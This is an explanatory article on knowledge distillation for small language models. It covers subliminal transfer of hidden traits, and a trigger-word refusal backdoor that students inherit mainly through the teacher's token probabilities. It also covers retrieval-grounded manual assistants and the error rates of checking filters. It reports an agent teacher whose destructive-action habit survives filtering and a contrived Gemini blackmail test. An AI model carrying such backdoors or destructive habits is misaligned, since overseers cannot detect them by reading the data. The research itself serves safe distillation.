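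cgorlla argues that no transfer should be expected because GPT-OSS and DeepSeek V4 Flash start from different models. The result fits this explanation, but CTGT never tested it with a student that shared DeepSeek's starting point. The small amount of text from DeepSeek could explain the result just as well. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen, but that would not show which explanation is right, because Qwen does not share DeepSeek's starting parameters either and already has some of the habit. A better test would use a student built from DeepSeek's own base model, taken before any training in what to avoid.

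Later work has complicated the condition. Penligent describes one 2026 account in which the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a matching direction. Another group found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same surrounding prompt in training and testing. Many small developers use LoRA, so an effect confined to it would still matter to them.

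Transfer also depends on how strongly the teacher shows the trait. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered two teachers towards unwanted behaviour by varying amounts and trained students only on harmless data. With Llama 2, transfer had a sharp threshold at a steering strength of 0.15, above which the transfer ratios were 0.25 and 0.32.

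Habits that are visible in the training text can pass between unrelated models. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) describes a Qwen teacher that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for them. Students built on Gemma and Llama picked up its motivated reasoning from its written answers. This could happen even with dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so no single answer broke a rule. However, the students saw the teacher's reasoning about choices, which is much closer to the habit than a list of numbers is to a liking for owls. The equivalent for a finance model would be a teacher that repeatedly argues for the riskier investment, with each example defensible on its own.

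### Written answers and token probabilities

In October 2026, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared two hidden properties of a teacher model in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*: knowledge from a benchmark it had trained on, and a backdoor that made it refuse any request containing a certain trigger but otherwise behave normally. The students learned from either lists of numbers or answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, using either the teacher's text or its token probabilities. The table gives averages over four students, two Qwen and two Gemma, each with a teacher from its own family.

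| Per cent | Before | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text only | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on GPQA | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Correct on ARC-Challenge | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Refusals when triggered | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

Students learned the benchmark knowledge from either the teacher's written answers or its probabilities, but they picked up the backdoor mainly from the probabilities. The backdoored teachers refused at least 99% of the triggered requests. The largest Gemma student refused 85.5% after training on its teacher's probabilities and 1.5% after training on the teacher's written answers, the same rate as before training.

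The GPQA gains are weak evidence by themselves. The students began at about the level of guessing on the test's 198 four-option questions, and a gain of 3 points is only six questions. Training on lists of numbers from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA also raised the smallest Qwen student's score, by 2 points. The same comparison is much more convincing on ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science. That student started at 50.0%. It scored 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher that had studied ARC's training questions, and 47.4% after training on numbers from one that hadn't.

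This also weakens the requirement that student and teacher share a starting model. The Qwen student has 0.6 billion parameters and its teacher 1.7 billion, so they can't have started from the same parameters. They come from the same family, though, and Qwen's developers use distillation to train its smaller models, which may have made the two similar enough for the effect to occur. The effect was inconsistent. The smaller Gemma student gained only 0.2 points on ARC from training on numbers, although its teacher was nearly 11 points ahead. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

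They suggest that the backdoor behaves differently because it is conditional. Training on ARC changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor hardly affects its text unless the trigger appears. The trigger that transferred best combined everyday words, such as "name", "difference" and "many". Suppose that one of these words alone raises the teacher's chance of refusing to 0.1%. If all 3,000 questions contained such a word, the written answers would include only about three refusals, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities would get a slight push towards refusing on every question.

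DeepSeek's censorship resembles a backdoor triggered by Chinese politics. If it works like one, training on DeepSeek's finance text would be unlikely to pass the censorship on, even to a closely related student, but training on its token probabilities might. That would be a second reason for CTGT's result, besides the different starting models. The result would then offer little reassurance to a developer who trains a student to match DeepSeek's probabilities directly.

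### Why reading the data is not enough

The lists of numbers in the ARC experiment contained no science questions, and a reviewer who read them all could not have told which teacher had studied the benchmark. Yet the same student model's scores differed by almost 9 points depending on which teacher's lists it trained on. The effect of a dataset depends on the model that wrote it and the model that trains on it, as well as on its content.

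Removing suspicious examples may not help either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, examined traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and, in a contrived test, blackmail. The team found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining data may still have carried the traits, while the new teacher's answers may have counteracted them.

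Records of an AI agent's actions can carry a hidden habit in the same way. Penligent describes an experiment in which the teacher tended to choose destructive operations and the researchers filtered out every explicit reference to them. In one configuration, the student still chose destructive actions 100% of the time, compared with 5% for the baseline.

The student therefore has to be tested, and the test must allow for paraphrase. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers used the same sentence for every refusal. The researchers searched the students' answers for that sentence and never found it, even in the answers of the student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests. A bank that wants to know whether its model has inherited DeepSeek's habits should test it with matched questions, as CTGT did, and also put those questions to the base model.

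### Permission to use a teacher's answers

A chatbot's terms of service may forbid training on its answers even if the student model copies nothing harmful or false. OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's bar them from using its services to build competing products or train competing models. It is less clear whether a narrow assistant for cardiologists competes with a general chatbot, and a developer who plans to sell one should get the answer in writing.

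The licences of open-weight models differ on this point. GPT-OSS has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* explains. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil from it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's output to improve other large language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this but required developers who distribute the resulting model to begin its name with "Llama". A developer has to check the licence of the exact version used, and of both models if the teacher and student are different.

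In 2026 these restrictions became an international dispute. After Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect such campaigns, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies and claimed that officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. That same week, China replied that American companies distil from Chinese models just as much, according to Staunstrup (2026) in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*.

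In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) set out the accusation at length in a joint advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the use of proxy services that hide where requests come from, which they say breaks the American companies' terms of use.

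China's reply does not address the complaint about broken terms. R1's licence allows an American company to distil it, whereas Claude's terms do not allow a Chinese company to train a rival on its answers. But some of the public evidence of copying is weaker than it looks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes tests by Chinese academics in which Qwen-Max's answers identified it as Claude and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. Distillation could cause that, but so could chatbot conversations that a developer unknowingly collected from the web.

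American companies have also made their models harder to distil. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries, at least in coding and defensive security. O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Developers who want to train on full traces now have more reason to use open teacher models, many of which are Chinese.

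Gorlla told Semafor that financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship would distort their view of, for example, the Chinese property market. CTGT uses no Chinese models in the products it sells. In its experiment, the student's own hints worked about as well as DeepSeek's, so a developer whose base model already knows the subject may not need an outside teacher, but a model can't write itself hints about facts it has never learned, such as a drug's dose.

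## Product-manual assistants: checking the teacher against documents

A document can supply facts that the base model never learned. An assistant for a television can receive the relevant section of the manual with every question, so it only has to find the answer there. The developer can check each training answer against the same section. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) used a Samsung television manual to test how much such an assistant gains from a stronger teacher. Llama-3-8B learned about as well from its own questions and answers as from GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o had corrected both sets.

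### The television assistant

Developers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation. A full system searches the documents for every question, but Lewis and colleagues skipped most of the search. They used 684 questions that annotators on an earlier project had written and matched to passages in the manual, and expanded each passage to the whole section. They also took shoppers' questions from community forums and had GPT-4o pick the closest section for each. For a question about how many inches the television sticks out from the wall, the closest section was about fitting an anti-theft lock. In a sample of 100 forum questions, only 26 had an answer.

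An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained information that was not in the manual. The researchers measured this in two ways. One was FactScore, an automatic method that uses a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) to break an answer into claims and check each one against the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. The original version extracted claims sentence by sentence, which caused errors with lists. For example, it turned step 5 of some instructions into the claim that a PIN was 5, then marked that claim false. The researchers fixed this by extracting claims from the whole answer at once. FactScore also gave only half marks to answers that correctly said the information wasn't in the manual, so they did not use it on the forum questions. The scores in the table below come from 50 ordinary test questions, most of which had answers.

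Three doctoral students in linguistics also labelled answers to those 50 questions and to 50 from the forums. The last two columns show their counts out of 100. A justified "I don't know" counts as a good answer.

| Training questions and answers | Corrected by | Claims supported | Hallucinated answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| People's questions, Llama-3-8B's answers | Nobody | 88.0% | | |
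| The same | Llama-3-70B | 82.0% | | |
| The same | A researcher | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| The same | GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| Both by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Both by Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Both by Llama-3-8B, plus 100 with the wrong section | GPT-4o | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

GPT-4o itself scored 93.2%, with 9 hallucinated and 88 good answers. Only the student in the last row gave significantly more good answers than the untrained model, but even its fall in hallucinations, from 13 to 6, could be due to chance.

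The share of supported claims also favours long answers. On the ordinary questions, the student trained on Llama's own questions and answers wrote 55% more than the untrained model. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the student made about a third more unsupported claims per answer despite its better score. However, human labellers found hallucinations in 2 of its 50 ordinary answers, against 4 for the untrained model.

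### Why machine-written questions worked better

In the crowdsourced data, people wrote only the questions, and Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. Lewis and colleagues describe the result as synthetic data beating crowdsourced data, but the experiment does not compare a chatbot's answers with those of support staff.

When a model writes a question from a section, the section nearly always contains the answer, while a person's question may be vague or need information the section leaves out. The machine-written questions were also less varied and more predictable to Llama. The researchers think this made it easier to learn a consistent way of answering from the text.

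Some of the improvement was in completeness. The students trained on people's questions gave six or seven partial answers out of 100, about as many as the untrained model, while those trained on machine-written questions gave at most two. The prompt for answering people's questions specified short, conversational replies, which may have taught those students to leave things out. None of them beat the untrained model on supported claims, so fine-tuning an assistant that can already read a manual may make it worse.

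### What self-training says about the teacher

Neither test showed a real difference between the student taught by GPT-4o and the self-taught one. The GPT-4o-taught student did slightly worse on the 50 ordinary questions. It did slightly better on the 534 human-written training questions, which neither student had seen, with 89.6% of its claims supported against 88.8% for the self-taught student.

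Lewis and colleagues suggest that the benefit of GPT-4o's better answers was offset by their being less familiar to the student. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. They gave the untrained Llama each manual section and measured its perplexity on the two question-and-answer pairs written from that section, one by GPT-4o and one by Llama. They then subtracted the perplexity of Llama's pair from that of GPT-4o's. For example, if GPT-4o's pair scores 14 and Llama's 9 for one section, and 8 and 10 for another, the differences are 5 and −2. A "best blend" then takes Llama's pair for the first section and GPT-4o's for the second, and a "worst blend" does the reverse. Both blends took half their pairs from each model. Students trained on the best blend had 91.0% of their claims supported, compared with 88.3% for the worst, a significant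 difference.

The best blend may have succeeded because its answers were better grounded in the manual as well as more familiar. Perplexity is calculated with the manual section in the model's context, so claims that the section doesn't support will tend to raise it.

The experiment also used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to label the faults in each training answer and rewrite the faulty answers with as few changes as possible. When Llama-3-70B corrected the answers to people's questions instead, the student scored almost 6 points lower than with no correction. The researchers did not train a student on uncorrected machine-written pairs. Their result suggests that the model that writes the answers need not be stronger than the student, but it is not evidence that a developer can do without a strong checker.

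### Five hundred examples and a 30-question test

Aslan and Erdoğmus (2026), in *Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings*, built an assistant for the regulations of Düzce University in Turkey. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher for the university material. They compared training on 15,000 general instructions in Turkish, 2,000 questions and answers about the university without any source text, and 500 examples that included the relevant regulation. They report that the model hallucinated persistently with the first two datasets and reached 96.7% accuracy with the third. They conclude that data quality matters more than quantity.

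The 96.7% comes from one of three small tests of the third model:

| Test | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about the regulations | 30 | 27 (90.0%) |
| Mixed questions, including traps | 30 | 29 (96.7%) |
| Several steps of logic or arithmetic | 6 | 4 (66.7%) |

The 95% interval for 29 right out of 30 runs from about 83% to over 99%. The tests combined give 60 right out of 66, or 91%.

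The paper does not identify who wrote the test questions or who graded the answers. If GPT-5.2 wrote them from the same regulations as the training data, some could be near-copies of training questions, and the score would be weak evidence of how well the model answers real students' questions. A stronger test would use questions collected from the registry office, about regulations kept out of the training data, and have staff grade the answers.

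The comparison also can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, because the two training sets taught different tasks. The 500 examples trained the student to read a regulation in its prompt, while the 2,000 trained it to memorise facts such as staff contact details, which it may have had no way of knowing. Aslan and Erdoğmus give no accuracy figures for the other two models and did not test the untrained Qwen with the regulations in its prompt. That baseline matters because the untrained model in the television study beat several trained ones.

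An assistant can also answer wrongly when it has the right text. A student with a grade average of 2.00 asked about taking courses from a later semester, which requires 2.25. The assistant gave the correct rule but the wrong answer: "Yes. You can take them if your GPA is 2.25 or higher."

### Checking one answer against its source

The process starts with one section of a document. The developer gives it to the teacher, asks for questions and answers that use nothing else, and stores the section's original text with each pair, as Aslan and Erdoğmus did. The television manual, for example, has a section on saving energy. It gives a menu path to Eco Solution and explains that Auto Power Off turns the television off if nobody uses it for 4 hours. Suppose the teacher writes this answer to a question about leaving the television on overnight:

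> Open Settings, then General, then Eco Solution, and turn on Auto Power Off. The TV will switch off after 4 hours without use. You can shorten this to 1 hour.

The developer then has a model split the answer into claims, and a second model, preferably from another family, looks for the words that support each one:

| Claim | Evidence in the section | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Power Off is under Settings, General, Eco Solution | The menu path | Supported |
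| The television switches off after 4 hours without use | "no operation for 4 hours" | Supported |
| The user can shorten this to 1 hour | None | Unsupported |

The developer can delete the whole answer or have a model remove the third claim and check the result again. The checker should also confirm that the answer fits the question, because the reply about the grade average would pass a check that covered only its claims about the rule. A person who knows the subject should check random samples of the accepted and rejected answers.

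This process checks only whether the documents support an answer, so a false answer can still pass. If the manual is out of date or a medical leaflet gives the wrong dose, an answer that repeats the error will pass. The developer therefore needs to track document versions and remake the affected examples when a document changes.

### How many errors a filter leaves

Suppose a teacher writes 5,000 answers and 10% of them are wrong. That is a plausible rate even for current models. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they had been given. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the good ones:

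| | Good | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Rejected | 225 | 400 | 625 |
| Kept | 4,275 | 100 | 4,375 |

The kept data has an error rate of 100/4,375, or 2.3%. In general, if a fraction $e$ of the answers is wrong and the checker catches a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction $r$ of the good ones, the error rate afterwards is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

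Real checkers can be worse or better than this. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company developing a fact-checking system, tested two commercial models on 29,320 claims with known labels. Each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and rejected about 11% of supported ones. At those rates, 165 errors would remain among 4,170 answers, or 4.0%. The filter in *VisionFoundry* (2026), a project that generates images and questions for training, did better. A manual audit found that it had accepted 1 of 31 wrong examples and rejected 10 of 109 good ones. At those rates, 0.4% of the remaining answers would be wrong, but 31 wrong examples are too few to measure the filter precisely.

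Filtering discards more good answers when the answers are long. If an answer contains five claims and the checker wrongly rejects 11% of good claims independently, a fully correct answer passes only 56% of the time. The filter also rejects more of the bad answers, but if each of those has one false claim, the error rate among the kept answers is still 4.0%. The developer therefore loses nearly half the good answers without reducing the error rate further, which is a reason to repair single claims instead of deleting whole answers.

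A developer who can cheaply generate more answers can be strict about which ones to keep. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, both commercial models confidently rated only a fifth of the claims as supported, but 98.7% of those claims were in fact supported.

### When the checker shares the teacher's blind spots

The calculation assumes that the checker has the same chance of catching every error. Suppose instead that half of the teacher's 500 errors are ones the checker would make too, so it catches none of those, and that it still catches 80% of the rest. It then leaves 250 + 50, or 300 errors, among 4,575 answers. A second checker with the same rates for catching errors and rejecting good answers would normally reduce the errors a great deal, but not if it has the same blind spot:

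| | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, no blind spot | 100 | 2.3% |
| Two checkers, no blind spot, independent | 20 | 0.5% |
| One checker with the blind spot | 300 | 6.6% |
| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 260 | 6.0% |

The remaining errors are also more harmful to a student than random slips, which vary from answer to answer. A shared misconception is likely to appear in the same form each time, so the student trains on it repeatedly. Running the same checker again to estimate the error rate would miss all 250 remaining errors.

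Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on problems with known answers. They measured the benefit of a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example, the benefit is 7.7 points without the blind spot and 3.4 with it. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from models in other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong answer that they or a closely related model had written.

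Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together nearly eight times as often as independent judges would. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

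$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes contained about as much independent evidence as those of 1.4 independent judges. Ten open-model judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. A panel whose votes contain more independent evidence can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share.

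Their judges had no source document to consult. A checker with access to the manual can look up how long Auto Power Off takes, so mistaken background knowledge it shares with the teacher should matter less. It can still misread a condition or a table the same way the teacher does. The human sample should therefore include extra examples of exceptions, thresholds and negations, where such misreadings seem most likely.

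### Questions the documents do not answer

A filter can also remove examples that the student needs. In *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), a Qwen3-4B student learned to answer questions from passages found by a search. One common filter keeps a training question only if the search finds the passage the question came from. The student then never trains on unhelpful passages and learns to rely on whatever it receives. On a computing test, the untrained model scored 68.0% without passages and 63.6% with them. Training on filtered examples lowered the score with passages to 61.8%, while training on a random, unfiltered selection raised it to 67.6%.

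Varshney and Yadav's own method reached 68.2%, partly by training the student to give the right answer even when the passages lacked it. The student could not reliably recall many of those answers, and earlier experiments showed that training on such answers can encourage guessing. A multiple-choice test does not penalise guesses, but a wrong guess about a drug dose may harm the person asking.

For a manual assistant, the method in the television study is safer. The researchers copied 100 training questions, replaced the correct section with a random one, and had Llama write a reply to each. In one reply, Llama said it couldn't find anything about selecting Dynamic mode in the section provided, which shows the user that the assistant understood the question. The student answered 44 of the 50 forum questions well, up from 36, compared with 41 for GPT-4o. The student never said it couldn't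 find an answer that was in the section.

### When a teacher is worth having

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how a teacher's value depends on the amount of other data and the student's size. The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher on a general instruction dataset, then trained smaller students on the same data with and without the teacher's probabilities. With 10,000 examples, the teacher raised the average score by 0.6 points for a student with 1 billion parameters, 2.4 points for 3 billion and 2.1 points for 8 billion. The advantage had mostly disappeared by about 80,000 examples. With all 939,000, the largest student did equally well without the teacher. A stronger teacher, also trained on other data, still added about 4 points.

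They also tested three narrow tasks with only about 1,000 training examples each. The teacher first learned from these examples and then answered 100,000 machine-written questions. The students trained first on its answers and then on the original examples, using the teacher's probabilities in the second stage. Each task has its own measure, scored out of 100.

| Task | Training | 1B student | 3B student | 8B student |
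|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese–English translation | Original examples only | 68.0 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| | Teacher's answers first | 78.7 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Summaries of dialogues | Original examples only | 37.0 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| | Teacher's answers first | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| School science questions | Original examples only | 26.7 | 64.3 | 78.0 |
| | Teacher's answers first | 70.3 | 80.5 | 85.7 |

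The smallest student gained most on every task. Its 44-point gain in science partly reflects its very low starting score, since guessing would score about 25. The 8-billion-parameter student gained less than a point in translation but nearly 8 in science, where the teacher was further ahead of it. Most of the benefit came from the first part of the machine-written data, and further examples added less and less.

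A developer with about 1,000 expert-written examples and a very small student therefore has good reason to use a teacher. If the student has 8 billion parameters, it makes sense to compare it with the teacher on the task first, because there is little to gain if they perform similarly. If the answers are in a manual, the student may be able to write its own training data, and the money may be better spent on a strong checker and a person to audit it.

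Liu and colleagues warn that the teacher's hallucinations can still pass to the student. Finishing the training on human-written examples will not reliably remove them. If the teacher gives the wrong dose for a drug that none of the 1,000 expert answers mentions, the second stage does not directly correct it.
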